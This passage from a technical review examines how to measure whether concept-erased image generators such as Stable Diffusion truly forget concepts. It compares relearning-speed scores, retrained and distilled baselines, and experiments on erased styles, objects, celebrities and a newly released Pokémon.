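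If the inference is correct, we can't tell from AdvUnlearn's slow relearning whether its U-Net has forgotten Van Gogh's style. The U-Net is the same as the original model's, so pairing it with the original text encoder would bring the style back without any training. A never-trained model with an ordinary text encoder might learn the style faster than AdvUnlearn did, which would make savings negative even though AdvUnlearn's U-Net had lost nothing.

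## Scoring relearning speed and comparing it with retrained models

The relearning tests on image generators lacked a retrained model for comparison. Researchers have made this comparison for classifiers and language models, which can be small enough to train twice. They work in machine unlearning, the wider field that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had been trained without some of its data. They have also proposed scores that use more of the relearning curve than a single count of steps, and one group has applied such a score to Stable Diffusion.

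### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

The simplest score is relearn time, which is how long the unlearned model takes to regain the original model's accuracy when it is trained again on the forgotten data. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, credit this measure to Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) and to Tarun and colleagues (2021), and write that both groups measured it in seconds. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), instead counts epochs, or full passes through the forgotten data.

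Relearning time in seconds depends on the hardware and on how much computation each step takes. In Liu and Zhang's tests, reversed ESD took longer than DreamBooth even though it ran for less than half as many steps. Counting epochs avoids this problem but is coarse. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, has 5,000 training images per class. In batches of 128, one epoch on a single class takes 40 steps, so a model that relearns the class in 2 steps and one that needs 39 would both have a relearn time of one epoch.

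The choice of finish line can distort the score even more. Suppose the original model recognised 95% of the forgotten images. The unlearned model gets back to 94% in four epochs, then hovers just below 95% until a lucky fluctuation takes it over the line in epoch 30. Its relearn time is 30 epochs, although it had recovered almost everything after four. The anamnesis index avoids this by stopping the count once accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original. It then divides the unlearned model's count by that of a retrained model:

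$$\text{AIN} = \frac{N_{\text{unlearned}}}{N_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If both models use the same threshold, savings equals $1 - \text{AIN}$. According to *Machine Unlearning*, an AIN near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and an AIN far below 1 suggests that information remains. An AIN above 1 means negative savings.

The index still uses only one point from each curve. If two models reach the threshold at step 100, they get the same index, even if one had nearly reached it by step 10 and the other made no progress until step 90.

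### Adding up the excess loss

Tran and Woo's score, the relearning convergence delay (RCD), uses the whole curve. At each relearning step, it takes the loss on the forgotten data and subtracts the lowest loss that training can reach. The difference is the excess loss, and the score is its sum over all steps:

$$\text{RCD}_K = \sum_{t=0}^{K} E_t, \qquad E_t = L(\theta_t) - L^*$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the unlearned model's weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, $L$ for the loss on the forgotten data and $L^*$ for its lowest value. The full definition uses an integral to infinity instead of a sum, and $K$ is the step at which the tester stops.

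In a hypothetical example, one model's excess loss is 4, 2, 1 and 0 at successive steps, and another's is 4, 3, 2 and 1. Adding these up gives scores of 7 and 10, so the model that relearns more slowly gets the higher score, as intended. However, the second model hasn't finished relearning. If its excess loss stayed at 1 for another ten steps, its score would rise to 20, so scores are only comparable if the testers ran every model for the same number of steps.

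A high score can also come from a high starting loss. If the excess loss starts at $E_0$ and shrinks by a constant factor $r$ at each step, the total is $E_0/(1-r)$. Three more invented models show the effect:

| Excess loss at the start | Loss removed per step | Steps until excess loss is 0.5 or less | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | half | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | half | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | a quarter | 8 | 16 |

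The first two models learn at the same rate, but the second has twice the score because its starting loss is twice as high. The third model has the same score as the second but needs twice as many steps. Dividing each score by the model's starting loss would separate speed from starting loss, giving 2, 2 and 4.

This matters for erasure because some methods, such as GIFT and gradient ascent, deliberately raise the loss on images of the concept. A model erased this way could get a high score without relearning more slowly, and its higher loss can be measured before any relearning.

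### An upper bound on the delay

Tran and Woo prove a bound on the score for plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The bound multiplies the starting excess loss by the condition number $\kappa$:

$$0 \leq \text{RCD} \leq \kappa E_0, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}$$

$\lambda_1$ measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction at the unlearned weights, and $\lambda_d$ does the same for its least curved direction. A loss with a high condition number resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the walls, so it moves slowly along the floor.

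In the proof, the step size is $1/\lambda_1$. Each step then removes at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the excess loss, and adding up what is left gives a geometric series:

$$E_{t+1} \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)E_t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t E_0 = \kappa E_0$$

With a condition number of 10 and a starting excess loss of 4, for example, the score can't exceed 40.

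The proof assumes that the loss is convex, which rules out separate valleys, and that the condition number never rises during training. It also assumes that training ends at the same weights wherever it starts. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. Their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes $\lambda_d$ zero or negative and the bound infinite or meaningless.

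Even for a convex loss, the bound is of little use to a developer who wants relearning to be slow, because it only limits how long relearning can take. The only guaranteed minimum is zero. Suppose the loss is quadratic with a condition number of 1,000, and the unlearned weights are wrong only in the most curved direction. The first step then reaches the lowest loss. If the excess loss starts at 4, the score is 4, although the bound would allow 4,000.

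Tran and Woo nevertheless based an unlearning method on the two factors in the bound. Besides ordinary training on the data the model should keep, it has two components. Gradient ascent on the forgotten data raises the starting loss. The other component mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step, because freshly initialised networks tend to have high condition numbers:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{init}}$$

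$\theta_{\text{init}}$ is a newly drawn set of random starting weights. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, the value they used for Stable Diffusion, 1,000 steps would shrink the original weights by about 10% if the rest of the training did not restore them.

### Eight erased versions of Stable Diffusion

Tran and Woo erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and SalUn. They ran each method in its plain form, with gradient ascent, with noise and with both. For each model, they generated 1,000 images from ten I2P prompts to measure nudity. They then made the models relearn the concept and calculated the delay. A higher delay means slower relearning or a higher starting loss.

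| Erased model | Nudity score before relearning (%) | Relearning convergence delay |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.3 | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 41.5 | 526.7 |
| ESD with noise | 22.4 | 524.1 |
| ESD with both | 33.0 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 50.0 | 530.4 |
| SalUn with gradient ascent | 33.7 | 523.8 |
| SalUn with noise | 27.2 | 525.4 |
| SalUn with both | 25.0 | 506.5 |

All six modified models scored lower than the plain version of the same method, although the additions were expected to increase the delay. Using both additions lowered the score most, by 3.9% for ESD and 4.5% for SalUn. The two plain models also produced more nudity than most of the modified ones, so models that suppressed nudity better did not relearn it more slowly.

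The highest score is only 6% above the lowest, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. Tran and Woo conclude that all the methods are about equally vulnerable to this kind of relearning. After relearning, the models' images closely resembled those of the original model.

Their "plain ESD" is also weaker than the usual method. It trains the model to match the original model's prediction without a prompt, which is ESD at strength $\eta = 0$. The version with gradient ascent has the target

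$$2\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

which is Gandikota and colleagues' ordinary ESD at $\eta = 1$. The table therefore implies that ordinary ESD relearned slightly faster than the weaker version.

That is surprising, because the stronger version should start with a much higher loss. Relearning trained each model to match the original model's noise prediction for the harmful prompt. If both erasures had reached their targets exactly, the weaker model's prediction would be off by $d$, the shift that the prompt causes in the original model, and the stronger model's by $2d$. Since the loss is a squared distance, the stronger model would start with four times the excess loss, yet its delay was 2% lower. Either the erasures fell well short of their targets, or the stronger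 model relearned much faster, which cancelled out its higher starting loss. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

The training target also makes it harder to infer from the scores how much the erased models retained. These models learned from the predictions of a model that could still draw nudity, so they may have copied part of what they regained. Without the score of a model never trained on nudity, we can't tell whether ESD's score of 538 means it removed nearly all of the concept or almost none of it.

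### Why the optimiser matters

Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to the optimiser. They designed their method for gradient descent, but gradient descent alone can't train Stable Diffusion, so they used Adam for the relearning. The two update a weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$ differently:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

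In these formulas, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and $v$ is a running average of their squares. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator and corrects both averages early in training. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ cancels most of the gradient's scale, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

This can remove the obstacle that a high condition number creates. For example, the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$ has a condition number of 1,000. Starting from $x = y = 1$, gradient descent with a step size of 1/1000 sets $x$ to zero immediately but shrinks $y$ by only 0.1% per step, so $y$ is still 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Adam moves $x$ and $y$ by the same amount at each step, and with a learning rate of 0.01 it brings both close to zero within a few hundred steps. The advantage is smaller when the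 valley runs diagonally across many weights, because Adam rescales each weight separately.

Adam also weakens defences that shrink the gradient, such as Gao and colleagues' meta-unlearning. Under gradient descent, a smaller gradient shortens each step and also makes the loss fall less over a given distance, so a gradient a third as large cuts progress per step to about a ninth. Adam keeps the step about the same length, so progress falls only to about a third.

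This does not explain why the additions made relearning faster, and Tran and Woo only suggest that Adam's dynamics are responsible. But it shows why slow relearning under one optimiser is weak evidence that the concept was removed. The model may still have everything it needs to draw the concept, but with weights that this optimiser is slow to move from their starting point. Testers should therefore try several optimisers and record the fastest relearning.

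A low learning rate can also hide differences between methods. In Tran and Woo's tests on classifiers, the methods' scores for forgetting whole classes drew closer together as the learning rate fell, and at 0.000001 they were almost indistinguishable. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same.

### Classifiers retrained without the forgotten data

For classifiers, Tran and Woo did train the comparison model. They removed part of the training data, trained a new network on the rest, and then trained both this network and the unlearned models on the removed data. Their score adds up the share of forgotten images that a model misclassifies after each of 100 epochs. In one comparison, the retrained model scored 44.91, and a model that had unlearned by training on random labels scored 30.82. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forgotten data away from the original model's,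 scored 8.37. A model that only continued training on the remaining data scored 4.32.

These scores are 31%, 81% and 90% lower than the retrained model's. That resembles savings, but some of the gap can exist before relearning begins. In another of their experiments, on 100 classes of small pictures, the model that had continued training on the remaining data still recognised 91.9% of the forgotten images, compared with 56.0% for the retrained model. Because of that difference, the unlearned model would score lower even if both then learned at the same rate.

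A retrained classifier can recognise more than half of the images it never saw because it has learned the same classes from other pictures. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate this general ability from knowledge of the forgotten images. They made vision classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which left accuracy on those examples at around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the data meant to be kept. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100%, even though the fine-tuning data included none of them.

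Siddiqui and colleagues saw this with many unlearning methods, while a model retrained without the examples stayed at 50%. The comparison rules out the two main explanations other than retention, which are that fine-tuning taught the models the missing examples or made them better at recognizing the classes in general. Either would have improved the retrained model too. Gao and colleagues used similar reasoning when they fine-tuned image generators on dogs and desks, but they didn't include a retrained model.

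Siddiqui and colleagues also found that two properties of the weights predict how well a model resists relearning. One is the distance between the original and unlearned weights. The other is linear mode connectivity, which asks whether the loss stays low along the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

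If it does, the unlearned model is still in the same valley as the original, and fine-tuning has an easy path back.

Anyone with both sets of weights could measure these properties for an erased image generator without training anything. Models erased with UCE or CeFlune would probably be close to the original because these methods change so few weights. But being close to the original may not always predict fast relearning in image generators. SPM leaves all the original weights in place, yet Polowczyk and colleagues' LoRA restored few garbage trucks.

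### How much a retrained classifier recovers

A retrained model can also do surprisingly well in a recovery test. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) used ten methods to make classifiers unlearn one class at a time. The researchers then adjusted only the final layer, without using real images, and measured how well the model recognised the forgotten class. They ran the same test on models retrained without that class.

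These are the average percentages of forgotten-class images that the models recognised, before and after the adjustment. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 → 32.7 | 0.0 → 46.7 |
| Continued training on other classes | 0.0 → 32.0 | 0.1 → 33.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 → 33.2 | 1.0 → 75.0 |
| SalUn | 8.4 → 80.9 | 0.0 → 35.7 |
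| Bad Teacher | 1.1 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 97.1 |

The retrained model in the first row had never seen the class, yet it rose almost as far as SCRUB, which went from 0% to 33.2% on CIFAR-10. SCRUB's rise therefore need not mean that suppressed knowledge returned, since features that a network learns from cats and horses also help it separate dogs from everything else. Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy an incompetent one on the forgotten class, recovered three times as much as the retrained model, so it must have left much of the model's knowledge of that class in place.

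The results for SCRUB and SalUn depend heavily on the dataset. SCRUB matched the retrained model on CIFAR-10 and far exceeded it on CIFAR-100, and SalUn did the reverse. A tester therefore can't assume that how much a method retains on one dataset will hold on another.

Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and damage in a relearning score. It uses the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, $R_f$, and one minus the loss of accuracy on the other classes, $R_r$. They then subtract the score of the model retrained without the same class:

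$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}, \qquad \Delta\text{RS} = \text{RS}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{RS}_{\text{retrained}}$$

A model can't get a high score by labelling everything as the forgotten class, because its accuracy on the other classes would collapse. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models average 0.33 for $R_f$ and 0.97 for $R_r$, which gives a score of about 0.49. The highest scores for a single class were 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CIFAR-100, also for models that had never trained on that class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore count a high score as evidence of retention only if it exceeds the retrained model's.

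Their main table reports the largest excess among the ten classes tested on each dataset, which may make retention look more common than it is. Even if an unlearned model were no different from a retrained one on average, random variation would put it ahead on some classes. On CIFAR-10, the largest excess for continued training is 0.18, although its average recovery is slightly below that of the retrained models.

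These scores measure how far a model recovers rather than how fast, and adjusting the last layer of a classifier is a much smaller task than training a generator to produce images of a concept. The baseline should still be nonzero for diffusion models, because a model trained without any images of churches could already generate walls, windows and towers.

### Language models with the same outputs and different weights

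Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested more directly whether relearning speed reveals something that outputs do not. They trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They aimed to make the first model forget Korean, and the second served as the retrained model.

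They began with an ideal form of unlearning, which is impossible in practice because it requires the retrained model. They trained the bilingual model to copy the retrained model's predictions on both English and Korean text until their predictions were almost identical. They also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the same predictions. Together with the retrained model, this gave them three models that behaved alike, but only the one that started as the bilingual model had ever learned Korean.

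Lee and colleagues then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and recorded the best result from any learning rate at each point. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the retrained model did, while the one that had started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the retrained model.

The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It also held at every learning rate tested.

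The experiment supports the reasoning behind savings. The three models started with nearly the same outputs and trained on the same Korean text, so the faster learning had to come from what remained in the weights. The randomly initialised network had also been trained to imitate a model without Korean, so this training alone doesn't make a model learn Korean quickly.

The result suggests that even if the training targets in ESD or SDD came from a diffusion model that had never seen the concept, the erased model could match them perfectly and still retain enough in its weights to relearn the concept quickly. The head start may be very different in size from the language model's, because Korean made up half of that model's training data, whereas a painter's style is a tiny part of what Stable Diffusion learned.

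### Distillation as a substitute for retraining

Lee and colleagues also distilled models that ordinary unlearning methods had produced, training fresh networks to copy those models' predictions instead of the retrained model's. The fresh networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some relearned at close to the retrained model's speed.

How much distillation improved resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the unlearned model. In the arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method MaxEnt, which makes the model's answers on the forgotten task as uncertain as possible, left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, the forgotten task. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forgotten task, left 62% and 6.8%. Distilling the RMU model gave a smaller improvement.

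To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation as the retraining. UNDO resembles the noise step in Tran and Woo's method, but it damages the weights much more and repairs the model using only the unlearned model's outputs.

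The same approach could give testers of image generators a comparison model. They would train a new U-Net to copy the erased model's noise predictions, then teach the concept to both. If the erased model learned faster, the extra speed would probably come from weights that the new U-Net hadn't inherited. The new U-Net would have to start from random weights, because a copy of the original weights could carry the concept along. Developers often distil diffusion models to make them faster, and they commonly start from such a copy.

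The amount of compute required remains a problem at full scale. If UNDO needed the same share of retraining compute for image generators, applying it to a model like Stable Diffusion 2.0 would still take 90,000 to 120,000 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for retraining.

### A baseline for relearning in diffusion models

A recent test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows how even a rough baseline can change the interpretation of a relearning result. In *BEND*, Leghettas and Püschel (2026) made the model unlearn 48 memorised training images, which it could reproduce almost exactly. This is a narrower task than erasing a concept, since the model may still draw the same subject in other ways. On SSCD, a measure of how closely one image copies another, images generated from the memorised prompts scored about 0.77 against the memorised images before unlearning and 0.088 after unlearning with the paper's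 method, also called BEND.

Leghettas and Püschel then fine-tuned the model on other pictures the original model had generated from the same prompts, leaving out any that a clustering procedure had classed as copies. After 100 steps, similarity rose to 0.166. In the three runs, the model again produced at least one close copy for 8, 7 and 1 of the 48 images. Models treated with ReTrack, a competing method, relearned at about the same rate. Leghettas and Püschel conclude that neither method is robust to relearning.

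The rise in similarity doesn't show that the model had retained the images, though. The fine-tuning pictures had an average similarity of 0.165 to the memorised images, almost exactly the level the model reached. A model that had never memorised anything would probably end up near that level after learning from those pictures. The close copies are better evidence, but new learning could explain them too. For 10 of the 48 images, ReTrack's nearest match among the pictures classed as different scored above 0.5, the threshold that Leghettas and Püschel used to count copies.

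In the same paper, they chose ten CIFAR-10 images for unlearning from a small diffusion model's training set and compared them with 500 images the model had not been trained on. They added noise to each image, had the model reconstruct it and measured the similarity to the original. The ten training images scored 0.54 on average and the others 0.52, so by this measure the model had almost nothing to forget. Unlearning with ReTrack lowered the training images' score to 0.38, well below that of the other images, which suggests that it impaired the model's response to the ten images rather than making the model respond as if it had never been trained on them.

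A full relearning comparison would also be practical with diffusion models of this size. Researchers could train one model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on nine, leaving out trucks. After erasing trucks from the first model, they could teach both models to draw trucks using the same pictures, and repeat this with several optimisers and learning rates. To test whether distillation can replace retraining, they could also distil the erased model into a fresh one and teach it trucks in the same way. If it learned them at the same speed as the nine-class model, testers could use distilled models where retraining is too expensive.

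## How fast models learn characters and people they never saw

Retraining Stable Diffusion without a concept is too expensive for most researchers. They can find out more cheaply how fast a model learns a concept it never saw by teaching the existing model something missing from its training data, such as a subject that appeared after the data was collected or a private one like a family's dog.

Experiments of this kind show that Stable Diffusion often learns a new subject from a handful of pictures. Most report only the final result, not the number of training steps needed to calculate a savings score. They do show how well a model can score after fine-tuning when it had no earlier knowledge of the subject to recover.

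### One to five photographs

A standard DreamBooth run uses three to five photographs and about 1,000 steps. To find out how much the number of photographs matters, Ruiz and colleagues taught a model one particular corgi and one particular backpack, using between one and five photographs of each. They scored 40 generated images per model for likeness to the real subject:

| Photographs used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
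|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 0.798 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Backpack | 0.494 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.597 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a common kind of subject, like the corgi, from two photographs and sometimes one, but needs more for rarer objects like the backpack.

Part of the corgi's score may not come from the photographs, because corgis look alike and a picture of any corgi would resemble this one. The table has no column for zero photographs, so it can't show how much this matters, but another experiment gives a rough idea. After Google's image generator Imagen had learned 15 subjects, its pictures of those subjects scored 0.684 on average, while its pictures of other things of the same kind, such as other dogs, scored 0.493. A score near 0.5, like the backpack's 0.494 from one photograph, can therefore mean only that the model draws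 the right kind of thing but the wrong individual.

Textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, captures individuals less well than DreamBooth. Across 30 subjects on Stable Diffusion, it scored 0.569 and DreamBooth scored 0.668. When people compared the two methods' pictures with photographs of the subject, they preferred DreamBooth's in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%. This suggests that a text vector alone can teach a model only part of what an unfamiliar subject looks like, which gives some support to Lu and colleagues' use of textual inversion to look for erased concepts.

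Later methods need even fewer pictures. *DreamTuner* (2023) works from a single image. It feeds that image into the model through an additional subject encoder, then improves the likeness with a few steps of fine-tuning similar to DreamBooth's. Because the encoder supplies much of the likeness, the small number of steps doesn't show how fast the image generator would learn the subject by itself.

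A model needs far more images to learn a person during its original training than during fine-tuning. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 needed about 364 training images of a celebrity to imitate that person's face. Fine-tuning needs fewer because it repeats each image many times. A 1,000-step run on four photographs, with one photograph per step, uses each photograph 250 times.

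DreamBooth doesn't always succeed. When Zheng and Yeh (2023) used it in *IMMA* to teach Stable Diffusion ten individual objects from four to six photographs each, the model failed to learn two of them, a chair and a lighthouse.

Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth tests used half as many training steps as Ruiz and colleagues did and a fifth of the learning rate, so new learning may explain less of the recovery they saw. If both groups used Adam, Liu and Zhang's runs could move each weight only about a tenth as far. A model might fail to learn a new object under those settings, in which case more of the recovery would have to come from retained knowledge. Training a model on a few new objects with exactly the same settings would show whether it can learn them.

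### A Pokémon newer than the model

The clearest test of a model that never saw the concept uses Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) chose this character as a harmless example to test whether fine-tuning can add a concept that was completely absent from the training data.

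They first tried to generate Sprigatito by prompting, using simple prompts, such as the character's name, and 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, with five attempts at each. None of the images showed Sprigatito. The model could presumably draw green cats, but it couldn't produce this particular one from a description.

Creţu and colleagues then trained a LoRA on 200 pictures of Sprigatito from a Google search and asked the model to draw the character wearing glasses. When they trained both the U-Net and the text encoder, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito with glasses. One member of the team judged the images. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about seven percentage points either way.

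Polowczyk and colleagues' LoRA restored parachutes to 82% in a model from which ESD had erased them. The Sprigatito score is slightly higher, although the model in that test had no Sprigatito to recover, so a high score after fine-tuning can evidently come from new learning alone. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which subject is easier to learn. For example, Creţu and colleagues had 200 pictures, while Polowczyk and colleagues had 33.

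Copying is unlikely to explain the glasses, because few of the 200 pictures can have shown Sprigatito wearing any. The model had to combine the new character with something it already knew. A model can therefore pass a test like this even if it had never been trained on the character before.

Creţu and colleagues don't report how many steps the training took, and they scored only the finished model. Their experiment shows that a model can reach a high score on a concept it was never trained on, but not how fast. Learning speed would be easy to measure, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1.4. A tester could erase several older Pokémon from it, then train it on equal numbers of pictures of those characters and Sprigatito, generating test images every ten steps.

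### The shuffled name

The name might have helped. "Sprigatito" contains "gatito", Spanish for "small cat", so the text encoder may already have connected it with cats. To check, Creţu and colleagues shuffled the letters into "Gtriiaostp" and used that in the captions instead.

With the shuffled name, the model could draw the character and put it in a forest after training the U-Net alone. But it couldn't reliably draw the character wearing glasses, which it could do with the real name. When Creţu and colleagues trained the text encoder as well, 85 of 100 images showed the character with glasses, close to the 87 for "Sprigatito".

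They don't explain why glasses were harder than a forest. It may be because a forest only has to appear behind the character, while glasses have to sit on its face. The text encoder processes the whole prompt together, so its vector for "glasses" depends on the surrounding words. If the character's name sounds like a small cat, that vector may already fit a creature with a face. A jumble of letters doesn't indicate what is wearing the glasses, and training the U-Net can't change how the encoder processes the prompt.

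The choice of name can affect the result of a relearning test. Suppose a tester teaches the same concept to an erased model as "church" and to a model never trained on it as "Gtriiaostp". The erased model may learn faster only because the text encoder already encodes what sort of thing a church is. The tester should therefore give both models the same rare token, or names that are equally informative to the encoder.

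The measured savings also depend on which parts of the model the tester trains. Training only the U-Net can make a never-trained model look like a slow learner, which would inflate the erased model's savings. For AdvUnlearn, it could instead understate them. If AdvUnlearn's altered text encoder slowed its relearning of Van Gogh's style, training both the U-Net and the text encoder should speed it up considerably, since training both helped with the shuffled name.

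### What a never-trained model already knows

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained without any images of Sprigatito, but it had already learned cats, cartoons and glasses, and probably many older Pokémon. It only had to learn a new combination of familiar parts from the 200 pictures.

Ruiz and colleagues measured how much a model gains from already knowing a subject's class. They taught Imagen five subjects using captions with the right class noun (such as "backpack" for a backpack), a wrong one, or none. Likeness to the subject averaged 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one, and 0.303 with none. Calling the backpack a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks. All the models trained on photographs of the same subjects, so the difference came from the existing knowledge that the class noun let them reuse.

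The model that had never been trained on Sprigatito could already draw cats and cartoons, so learning Sprigatito quickly would not show how fast a model learns something with no familiar parts. This is less of a problem for concept erasure, because a model never trained on the erased concept can usually draw its parts too. For example, a model with one Pokémon erased can still draw cats and cartoons.

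The comparison becomes unfair when the new subject's parts are much more or less common in the training data than those of the erased concept. A corgi would be a poor comparison for an erased French horn, because the training data contains so many dogs. People's faces are easier to match, since models like Stable Diffusion have trained on a very large number of them.

### Erased celebrities

Developers may want to erase a celebrity from a model so that users can't generate fake pictures of that person. One could test whether the face is gone by comparing how many training steps the model needs to relearn it with how many it needs to learn the face of a stranger who isn't in the training data. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

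The best evidence about erased celebrities comes from an experiment in which Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on photographs of other celebrities. They tested seven erasure methods, including ESD and UCE. With MACE, the share of portraits that a classifier recognised as the erased people rose from 4.2% to 39.1%, and with EraseDiff from 0% to 69.3%. Photographs of other people can't teach a model the face of someone it never saw, so the share for such a person would have stayed close to zero. The faces that returned must therefore have come from information still in the weights.

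Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain the effect. They found that some of an erased concept must return whenever fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap with those the erasure suppressed. If the same holds for a real U-Net, fine-tuning on faces is especially likely to bring back other faces, because a network probably uses many of the same weights to draw all of them.

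Training on the erased person's own photographs is a different test, and there is little published evidence on it. Polowczyk and colleagues brought back two celebrities after erasure with MACE, but show only example portraits. Zheng and Yeh tested a defence called IMMA, which adjusts a model's weights so that later fine-tuning works poorly. An ordinary model learned to draw particular people with a DreamBooth LoRA, and a model with IMMA did not. But nobody had erased these people from either model, so the experiment doesn't measure restoration. It also doesn't measure how fast a model learns people it never saw, because Zheng and Yeh describe them as celebrities, whom the model may already have known.

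Their results for erased objects are more informative. They used ESD to erase the same ten objects as Liu and Zhang, then trained a LoRA on 20 pictures of each. After three passes through the pictures, or at most 60 steps, the average recognition rate rose from 1.3% to 45.5%. The original Stable Diffusion had generated the training pictures, which probably made them easy to learn from.

Zheng and Yeh also tracked how similar the outputs were to the reference pictures during training, both for erased objects and for new objects they taught with DreamBooth and other methods. These measurements don't provide the missing comparison, because the new objects were individual things, such as one particular purse, while the erased ones were whole categories. The pictures and prompts also differed, and nobody had erased anything from the model that learned the new objects. Teaching the erased models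 a new category of object from 20 pictures, with the same LoRA settings, would have made the 60 steps much easier to interpret.

### Comparing a celebrity with a stranger

A tester can teach a celebrity's face and a stranger's face to the same erased model and compare how quickly it learns each. This keeps the model fixed, unlike a comparison with a retrained model, which uses the same concept on two different models. The method resembles Ebbinghaus's comparison between relearning an old poem and learning a similar new one, and it requires almost no resources.

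Verma and colleagues made the same substitution. To measure directly how many training images a model needs to imitate a concept, they would have had to train several models with different numbers of images of it, which they estimate could cost $10 million. They instead compared hundreds of people who already appeared in the training data different numbers of times, assuming that different people's faces are about equally hard to learn. That assumption is more plausible for an average over many people than for one pair, so a savings test should also use many celebrities and many strangers.

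Because the same erased model learns both faces, general damage to it should slow both. Teaching the same strangers to the original model would show how large the damage is. Li, Xiong and colleagues ran a similar check when they taught a particular dog to models erased of guns, but they report example pictures instead of step counts.

Choosing a person the model has never seen takes some care. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 started to imitate people at about 234 training images per politician and about 364 per celebrity. Someone with 150 images would probably fall below both thresholds, but the model might still have learned something about that face, so the safest choice is a person with no training images. Searching the captions for one spelling of a name isn't enough to confirm this, because only 172 images showed the actress Thandiwe Newton under that spelling,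 while another 12,177 showed her under "Thandie Newton".

The tester also needs a score that works for both celebrities and strangers. Suriyakumar and colleagues' classifier recognises only celebrities. Verma and colleagues used a face-recognition network that compares generated faces with photographs of the person. People the diffusion model had barely learned scored close to 0, and those it had learned best scored about 0.5. The scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. Another network they tested had trouble telling apart people from some demographic groups, which is a reason to match the strangers to the celebrities by age, sex and ethnicity.

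### How much room is left for savings

Even a well-designed comparison may find only small savings, because a few photographs are often enough to teach a model either face. Some of the training steps go into connecting the name in the caption with a face, and the model has to do this for a stranger and a celebrity alike. Suppose this takes $b$ steps, and learning a stranger's face takes another $f$. If the erased model kept a share $k$ of what it needs to draw the celebrity, then roughly

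$$N_{\text{stranger}} = b + f, \qquad N_{\text{erased}} = b + (1-k)f, \qquad \text{savings} = \frac{kf}{b+f}$$

With the invented values $b = 150$ and $f = 50$, a model takes 200 steps to learn the stranger. A model that had kept the celebrity's face completely ($k = 1$) would take 150 steps to relearn the celebrity, so savings could not exceed 0.25. In practice a model does both kinds of learning at once, but the limit doesn't depend on separating them exactly.

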